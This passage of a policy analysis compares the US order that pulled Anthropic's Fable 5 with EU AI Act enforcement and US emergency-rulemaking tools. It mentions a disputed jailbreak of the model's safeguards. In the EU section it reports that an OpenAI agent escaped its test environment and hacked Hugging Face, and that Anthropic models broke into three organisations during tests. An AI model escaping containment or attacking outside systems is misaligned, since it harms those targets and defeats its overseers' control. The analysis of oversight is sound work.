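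Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor match for a ban on Canadians and Germans, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "interim controls" for emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems to fit better, but it still requires an export to control.

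There are three candidates for what Anthropic was exporting:

| The export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it run | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter restricted the models, not particular answers |
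| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The rules have treated cloud computing as a service |

A control on the weights is the easiest to justify, and Rozenshtein accepts that it would fit the law, but it would also shut out some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards. The argument for controlling the model's answers relies on the definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is controlled, instructions for building it might be too. But most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all of them makes sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work. The legal case therefore depends on the disputed jailbreak.

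The government could justify stopping all use by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. On this view, a foreigner with unrestricted access to the model can eventually copy much of its ability.

The essay replies that the regulations have never treated a remote chance of extraction as a release. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release if it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, although a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The regulations also exempt widely distributed software, which might include a model with hundreds of millions of users. In January the House of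 Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it, although legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt.

The department's case is strongest for the weights and weakest for ordinary use, but the letter mostly stopped ordinary use. Officials might have done better with clearer rules, but the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Sanctions law was no easier to use, because it forbids controls on "informational materials".

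Few people could test any of this. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of agencies, so challengers have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence, but the letter did not specify what Anthropic would have to fix to get one.

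### When does a voluntary scheme become a licence?

Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any power to license models, but ten days later the government took two models off the market. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Before the letter to Anthropic, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications.

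The argument for that label is about incentives. A developer can skip the review without breaking any rule, but it knows that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers in an afternoon, that the president once told federal agencies to stop using a company's models, and that officials help choose which partners see new models first. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. A company that has to wait for approval before selling its product will see little difference between this and needing a licence.

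However, no law punishes a developer for declining, and the letter to Anthropic relied on a different power from the one in the order. The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and under it the government asks for a month. OpenAI, which might be expected to resist oversight, called in June for a stronger CAISI. Companies may cooperate because they want the government's help in finding flaws, or because its approval reassures their customers. Banks follow their supervisors' guidance for similar reasons, and few people would call that guidance a de facto licence.

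A licence applicant normally gets published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal, and these protections matter more than the label. A developer in the American scheme has a 30-day limit that it can't enforce and little else that the public can verify. If the government can in practice block a release, the developer bears much of the burden of licensing without the protections. The government also loses, because it cannot easily show that it treated two companies alike if the standard is secret.

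Anthropic's case shows why that is a problem. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. In March the Pentagon named it a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is challenging in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having "kicked" the company out of his building. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. All this is consistent with a grudge, but also with a genuine emergency involving a company that the administration disliked and that had itself advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Published criteria would have helped to show which it was.

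Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favouritism. The company's statement asked for a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that expects to pass such a test has an interest in proposing it, but the proposal still fairly describes what was missing.

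### What the speed bought

The clearest gain was showing that the US government can remove a dangerous model quickly. It acted when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Removing the model through an ordinary rule would have taken years, and the UK institute could only have published a warning. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks maintained, that speed may have prevented attacks on hospitals or power companies. A second gain is the 30-day window, which gives agencies a regular chance to find such problems before a launch, when fixing them disrupts nobody.

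Both the gains and the losses are hard to measure. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, attackers could have switched to it the same evening, and the shutdown protected hardly anyone. The government has not published a test that would show whether Anthropic was right.

The losses are easier to see. Customers lost a service without warning, including people who used it to defend their own systems. The administration also gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects few foreign businesses to rely heavily on a product that Washington can shut off overnight. Hickok is a critic of the order, however, and companies with no equally good alternative may accept the risk. Gary Marcus, who often criticises the AI industry, thought the ban would encourage Chinese-born researchers to go home.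 His forecast is plausible given the ban on Anthropic's own staff.

Outsiders also learned little from the episode. After the hydroxychloroquine authorisation, doctors learned from public trials that the drug did not work. Here, nobody outside government can learn whether the danger was real, whether the safeguards improved or what the next developer should do differently.

### Which protections would have cost little time?

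Officials had two good reasons for departing from normal procedure. First, a public hearing would have left the model available to attackers while lawyers argued, and an announcement might have prompted attackers to look for the jailbreak. Second, if the government published its benchmark, adversaries could work out which hacking techniques it can and cannot detect. Hickok, who otherwise opposes the order, accepts the second reason. Several protections would have been compatible with both concerns.

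The department could have put its evidence in writing and sent it to Anthropic with the letter. Sacks said officials had already asked the company to fix the flaw, so someone must have been able to describe it. A confidential description would have revealed little to anyone dangerous, because Anthropic built the model and already knew more about its abilities than most officials. Writing it would have taken perhaps a few hours, and the company could have used it to start a repair that night.

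A narrower order would have needed more thought. Commerce could have limited it to users in the countries named in the regulation it cited, but attackers can easily disguise their location. It could instead have required Anthropic to disable the model's coding help until the company repaired the safeguards. That might have removed much of the danger and left the rest of the service running, although coding is a large part of what customers pay for. Officials may have had good reasons to reject both options, but if so, they could have explained them in a sentence of the letter.

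Some protections could have followed the order without delaying it. CAISI could have run the disputed request on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a few other models over the next week and compared the results. If the other models had done as well as Fable 5, the government would have had to lift the ban or extend it to them. If they had done much worse, Anthropic's main argument would have failed. Either way, the public could have read a summary that left out the prompts. Just Security suggests that Commerce could also have explained the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely other models were to pose the same threat. Developers would then have known what to check before their next launch.

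The framework needed even less secrecy than the letter. The White House could keep the benchmark classified and still publish which kinds of ability make a model "covered", who decides, what happens on day 31, how a developer can dispute a designation and whether it may show the model to an ally's testers. Examination boards similarly publish their syllabus and pass mark but keep the questions secret. The White House had already written the framework by 3 August, so removing the sensitive passages would probably have taken only days.

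Congress could have protected the rest. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and requires no unclassified summary for legislators. Staff with security clearances could have compared the NSA's designations with the benchmark scores and checked whether companies with similar models were treated similarly. They could have done this after each decision, without delaying a release or an emergency order.

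## Does the EU AI Office's statutory route trade speed for due process?

The US government took two models off the market within hours, but it had to use a legal power written for exports. The European Union instead wrote a law for AI before acting. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office now has both technical staff and legal powers, a combination that neither the British institute nor its American counterpart has.

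### One office that tests and decides

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 as part of its digital department, not as a separate agency. The EU regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* uses "AI Office" to mean the Commission. The AI Act leaves most AI systems to national authorities but gives the Commission sole charge of general-purpose models, so their developers face one enforcer instead of 27. The national authorities are less ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for AI supervision, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

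With testers and lawyers in the same office, a finding can lead to an order sooner. But the same institution then investigates a company, accuses it and judges it. Companies have long complained about this in the Commission's competition cases, where judges can review the decision afterwards. The Commission is also a political body. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission's recent antitrust fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump. Commissioners who wanted to withdraw an American model from the market would have to consider trade as well as safety.

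### From notification to withdrawal

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion) to train it. This threshold doesn't measure danger directly, but a developer usually knows the figure before training ends. *Article 52*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Office could therefore hear of a model months before its launch.

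With the notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The article does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and give new reasons. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer would launch about four more models in that time. The wait spares the Office repeated requests but makes a mistaken designation slow to correct, unless a court intervenes.

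A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office. The Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A formal alert needs a simple majority, so 31 members must agree. The Office has two weeks to process an alert once it is complete, and can ask for more information. It must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it uses its powers.

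Those powers begin with requests for information. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets the Office demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Office can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, whereas the UK institute can only ask for such things.

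The Office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, from a list drawn up in advance or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert has worked under contract for any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects independence, but it may exclude some of the most experienced testers, because developers are among their main customers.

Article 93 then lets the Commission request changes to a model, restrict its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. To request measures that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model, though a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

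Under *Article 101*, a provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A very rich developer might pay and keep selling, at least for a while. A recall also can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a provider can insist on

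The Act borrows some of the provider's rights from a 2019 EU law on product safety. Under that law, an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes these rights as a safeguard.

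Before fining a company, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had few of these protections when it received the American letter in June.

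In an emergency, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. An unsafe release will often meet the second condition, because the Act obliges providers to reduce systemic risks.

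This emergency power has two weaknesses. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The Commission would probably reply that a power to request withdrawal is useless if the damage happens first, and no court has ruled on this yet. The regulation also sets no expiry date for an interim order, so a company must rely on the review that follows its hearing, and nobody has tested how prompt that review would be.

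### The code of practice

The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office was due to finish the code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied.

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, among them developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and published three drafts. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, 69 days late, which left companies 23 days to prepare instead of three months.

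By the start of August more than 20 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

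Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access. When the third draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights optional, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final safety chapter requires signatories to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the risk of discrimination.

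The workshops themselves are defensible, because only developers know what a test costs or which records they keep. The shift on fundamental rights is more troubling because it concerned which harms matter, a question on which companies have no special expertise. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, but a single company's refusal is weak evidence of balance.

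The objection about democratic control is partly right. Parliament voted for the duties and for having a code, but not for the code itself. The Commission organised the drafting and then, with the Board, judged whether the code was adequate. Parliament can question the commissioner about it, and a company can decline to sign, but a citizen who thinks the code is too weak has hardly any way to challenge it. The Commission could have reduced this problem by publishing a short explanation of each change that it or the chairs made at a developer's request.

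The code took a little over nine months from its first meeting, while the Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. Part of that gap likely reflects their different tasks, since the Act had to settle which duties would exist and the code only had to explain how to meet some of them. The EU also passed a full amendment to the Act in about eight months, less time than the code took.

### The Digital Omnibus

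That amendment, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, simplifies how the Act takes effect. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, by a year to 2 August 2028.

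Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many national authorities were not ready. Enforcing the duties on time would have punished companies for failing to meet standards that did not yet exist. But the delay makes job applicants and borrowers wait another 16 months for protection. The legislature acted quickly largely because it was postponing a deadline that was close, and it might not act as fast to impose a new duty.

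The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged but expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

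### The first four months

The Office's powers arrived just after two serious incidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. But Commission officials said both companies had told them before the news was public, according to Foo (2026). Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, however, that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public software repository.

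Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure those models, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

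On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Also in September, Soares quoted Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, who wrote that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and had sent formal requests. By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine.

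The investigation may also fail on a legal point. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exempts the escaped agents, since their developers were still testing them. The Commission replies that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life from the start of its main training run. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is uncertain whether an agent's accidental escape counts as such testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Office's powers are much clearer for models already on the market.

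### How much of the delay is legal?

Published figures for the Office's staff differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. McNeil reports an expansion of 38 people, who may not all be new recruits. Either way, the unit is smaller than the UK institute's technical staff of more than 100. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

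Suppose one evaluation takes six people six weeks, or 36 staff-weeks. Anthropic launched eight larger models in the 40 weeks to 9 November, so testing them all would have taken 288 staff-weeks. Testing the models of five developers launching at that rate would take 1,440 staff-weeks, which would occupy 36 people for the full 40 weeks and leave none of them free to read the answers to information requests.

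The Commission cannot easily solve this by hiring. It employs many technologists as contract staff, at pay that leading AI companies can easily beat, and it normally requires EU citizenship. That rules out most British and American testers as employees, though some sit on the scientific panel. The Commission's 2024 plans for the Office included a lead scientific adviser. More than two years later, it listed the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, among its preparations for enforcement.

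The table estimates how long the Office would need to request the withdrawal of a dangerous model in an ordinary case. The law sets the two weeks for the hearing, and the other figures are rough guesses informed by the 22 days that the first information requests took.

| Step | Waiting that the law requires | Fully staffed office | Office at its present size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information and read the answers | none | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
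| Get access and test the model | none | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Draft the request and get it approved | none | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Hear the provider | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |

On these estimates, the shortage of staff adds about six weeks, and the provider's right to a hearing adds two. Even the faster total, 49 days, is slightly longer than the median gap between Anthropic's launches. The Act allows the Office to test for systemic risk while it waits for the provider's answers, which could shorten the process further. If the provider refused to comply, fining it would take at least three more weeks to allow for its reply, plus the time to build a case that could withstand a court challenge.

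The law requires almost no waiting before an emergency order. If the Office had good evidence, for example from a developer's incident report or a foreign institute, it could probably issue an interim order within one or two weeks. It would need that time to check the evidence, write its reasons and get commissioners to agree. The American letter was faster, but it came without reasons that Anthropic could use. An EU order would cover only the EU market, so European users would lose access to the model while attackers elsewhere kept it.

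## How can rules and emergency orders be made quickly without dropping notice, reasons and review?

The European Commission wrote its emergency procedure before needing to use it. American agencies have had a general one since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act covers rules, which bind everyone in a category, and orders, which bind a particular party. It also lets an agency postpone some of the usual rulemaking steps if it can justify the delay.

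### Where ordinary rule-making spends its time

An agency normally starts by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. The agency must consider the comments, explain its final rule and usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Through this "notice-and-comment" procedure, companies learn what is coming and officials learn facts they lack. If the agency ignores an important objection, a court can cancel the rule.

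Notice, comment and review need not take years. Agencies usually allow about 60 days for comments on an important rule. The White House normally has up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version, and a major rule must wait 60 days before it takes effect. That adds up to about 300 days. But the 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) followed for a 2009 report took about four years on average, and one took nearly 14, though this is a small sample. Most of the time seems to go to study, drafting, internal approval and preparing for lawsuits, so an agency could save much of it without shortening the comment period.

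### Good cause and interim final rules

An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and publishes this finding with brief reasons. Notice may be impracticable if an aircraft part is failing in flight, and unnecessary if the agency is only correcting a misprint. Notice would be contrary to the public interest if the announcement itself did harm, for example by prompting shops to raise their prices before a price freeze.

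Many agencies then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public comments on it. This preserves consultation, provided the agency reads the comments and reconsiders the rule.

A 2012 GAO report found that agencies had published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. They cited good cause for 77% of those major rules. The GAO's sample included 123 major rules published without a prior proposal. Agencies invited comments on 77 of them but never answered the comments on 26, so they both invited and answered comments on only 51 of the 123, or 41%.

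The figures are old, and some of the rules carried out instructions from Congress that left little for comments to change. But the GAO also found that agencies often improved their rules when they responded to comments, so they probably missed some improvements when they didn't.

Courts can check whether an emergency justifies a rushed rule. In 2012 an appeals court struck down an interim rule that let a truck-engine maker pay penalties and keep selling engines that broke an emissions limit. The court saw no emergency except the company's own difficulty in meeting a standard it had known about for years. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted good cause for a rule requiring health workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Officials had taken two months to write the rule, but they had given a specific reason for urgency, the approach of winter.

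In 2020, however, the Supreme Court weakened the incentive to consult first. It upheld final rules on contraceptive insurance that two interim rules had already put into effect, because the agencies had since taken comments. An agency can now expect courts to uphold its final rule if it takes comments before finalizing it, even if it had a poor reason for not taking them before the interim rule.

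The good-cause exception can also be used outside emergencies. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to rely on it, where the law allowed, to skip public comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful. He argued in a memorandum that keeping an unlawful rule was contrary to the public interest. But commenters might dispute that a rule is unlawful.

### Do expiry dates prompt a real review?

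If a rule expires on a fixed date, someone has to act to keep it. An agency could issue an interim rule on AI testing that expires after nine months unless it has answered the public comments by then. The agency would lose the rule if it ignored the comments, whereas an ordinary interim rule would stay in force.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a presidential emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider ending it every six months. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. For more than four decades after the Act passed, neither house voted on ending any emergency. A president can renew an emergency just by giving notice, and usually has no reason to give up the power.

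The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. In September 2020 MPs debated the Act for 90 minutes and renewed it by 330 votes to 24. They could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so an MP who voted against them because of one power also risked ending sick pay for people with Covid-19. Ministers later let some of the powers lapse early.

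US drug control offers a closer parallel to AI, because chemists slightly change a banned molecule to escape the ban, much as developers replace one model with another. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a substance on 30 days' notice for up to two years, with a possible third year. In February 2018 it used this power against a whole class of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl. Police then found far fewer new variants, although deaths from ordinary fentanyl kept rising. When the ban was about to expire in 2020, Congress extended it and ordered the GAO to study its effects. Congress then extended the ban several more times before making it permanent in July 2025. The deadline led to a study, but a settled decision took more than seven years.

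Texas has done better with its own state agencies. Since 1977 most of them have had expiry dates, typically 12 years apart. Before each date, a standing commission with its own staff examines the agency, publishes a report and holds hearings. The legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and changed many others. The main differences from the national emergencies system are that someone other than the power's holder gathers the evidence, and that legislators can amend an agency instead of only keeping or closing it.

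### Letting an agency move the numbers

A legislature can avoid passing a new law each year by writing the purpose into a statute and letting an agency set the figures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce could raise this threshold by rule, along with the revenue and spending thresholds that trigger extra duties.

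Raising a threshold exempts developers from the rules as computing becomes cheaper, but it cannot bring in a model that reaches the same abilities with less computing. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations now would need about 10²⁵ in two years, and the Act would no longer cover it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member states. An American agency could have the same freedom if it had to publicly propose and explain each change.

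### Agreeing on changes before they happen

The FDA applies the same idea to single products. Medical software that uses AI can improve when its maker retrains it on new data, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new review.

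The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes what a plan should contain:

- A description of the specific changes the maker expects to make.
- A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the score the new version must reach, and how the maker will release the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

For example, a plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use the plan to release an update that falls below 92%, or to add tumour detection, which would change what the device is for. With a plan, the FDA does the demanding work once, whereas a maker that updates four times a year and waits five months for each review would need 20 months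 of reviewing for every 12 months of updates.

The plan keeps notice, evidence and the agency's consent, but moves them earlier. It depends on the maker running its own tests honestly, since the FDA does not check each update before release. The argument for this method is stronger than its track record, because there is still little public evidence on how devices with plans perform after several updates.

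It would also fit frontier models imperfectly, because a general-purpose model, unlike a brain-scan tool with one job, may gain abilities its developer did not plan. A plan for such a model could therefore limit its measured abilities instead of listing its changes. For instance, a developer might release an update without a new government test if the update used less than a tenth of the original training computation and the model's hacking and biology scores stayed within an agreed margin. The FRONTIER Act could provide a legal basis for something similar, since it requires a rule defining which modifications count as "substantial".

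### What sandboxes have shown

A regulatory sandbox lets a few companies try a product on real customers or in a simulated setting, under a regulator's supervision and sometimes with rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016. Firms could get a limited licence, a waiver or advice on how the rules applied, and in return accepted conditions such as a small number of customers and a plan to compensate anyone harmed.

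The authority accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds. In 2017 it reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. One would expect a high rate when a regulator picks a third of the applicants, so the figure is weak evidence of the tests' value.

In 2020, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements made a better comparison by matching sandbox firms with similar firms outside and using differences in when firms entered. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. This suggests that the sandbox reassured investors, though firms' unseen qualities may still explain some of the gain. More investment also does not show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

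The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, built its AI Airlock largely to learn. In December 2024 it chose five medical AI products for a pilot, including Philips software that summarises radiology reports. The companies and the agency worked on problems that existing rules handle poorly, such as how to test for invented findings in generated text and how to monitor a product in use. Taking part did not count as approval. The pilot gave the MHRA practical examples for future guidance, but with five products and no comparison group it cannot show whether patients got good products sooner.

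Sandboxes can also become a way to avoid rules. The SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The think tank campaigns for stronger regulation, but ten years is far longer than a test needs, since an agency has no reason to keep waiving a rule once it has learned whether the rule is necessary.

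### When can a hearing wait until after the order?

Rules and plans let agencies prepare for dangers they can foresee, but agencies also need a way to stop a particular model that turns out to be dangerous. The US Constitution sets the minimum procedure for doing so. The government may not take away property without due process, which usually includes a hearing beforehand.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had stopped before he had a hearing. It ruled that he could wait, because he could answer in writing beforehand and would receive back pay if he won. The Court weighed three factors that judges still use:

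1. How much the decision costs the private party.
2. How likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood.
3. What the government and the public would lose by adding the safeguard, including money and delay.

Judges seldom put numbers on these factors, but doing so makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose an agency has evidence that a model helps people attack hospitals, and thinks the evidence is 70% likely to be right. If it is right, the model does $40 million of harm each week it stays available. If it is wrong, each week of suspension costs the developer and its customers $50 million and prevents no harm. Assume that a hearing would show whether the evidence is right.

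| Procedure | Expected loss from waiting or from a mistake |
|---|---|
| Hearing first, taking two weeks | 70% × 2 × $40 million = $56 million |
| Order now, hearing decided in two weeks | 30% × 2 × $50 million = $30 million |
| Order now, hearing decided in 12 weeks | 30% × 12 × $50 million = $180 million |

The agency should act before a hearing only if it reviews the order soon afterward. The expected cost of a mistaken suspension is $15 million a week, so after about 26 days the emergency order becomes worse than holding the hearing first. If the evidence were only 30% likely to be right, the agency should hold the hearing first, because waiting two weeks would have an expected cost of $24 million, compared with $70 million for acting at once.

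A very short notice period may also be worth the delay. Giving the developer one day to respond in confidence would cost about $4 million in expected harm. If its answer cut the chance of a mistaken order from 30% to 20%, it would save $10 million. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic came without written evidence for the company to answer in that time.

The Supreme Court has required prompt review even when the stakes are small. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a stimulant. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing. But state law set no date for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so he might have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A developer that replaces its model every six weeks faces the same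 problem, because a ruling in its favor could come after it has stopped selling the model.

### Aviation's deadlines

The FAA has a working procedure for acting first. Besides certifying aircraft, it licenses pilots and airlines, and it can suspend or revoke a certificate at once if it finds an emergency in which safety requires immediate effect. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that also investigates crashes. The deadlines run as follows:

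| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The holder disputes that there is an emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order |
| The Board rules on that dispute | 5 days after the request |
| The holder appeals against the order itself | 10 days after receiving it |
| A judge holds a hearing | within 30 days of the appeal |
| The Board finally decides | 60 days after the FAA notifies it of the emergency |

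The Board decides within days whether the matter is too urgent to wait, and only later whether the pilot or airline did wrong. If it finds no emergency, they can keep flying during the appeal. The FAA has to prove its case at the hearing, and the pilot or airline can go to court afterwards.

A pilot who did nothing wrong can still lose two months of work. A sixty-day review would also be too long for many AI models, although the five-day check would stop the weakest orders well before then. The Board's judges can move quickly because they hear aviation cases all the time and have settled standards. A new AI tribunal would have neither advantage in its first year, and it would need technical staff with security clearances to examine a model's weights or a classified test.

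### Orders and monitors in the congressional bills

The three main AI bills in Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by early December 2026.

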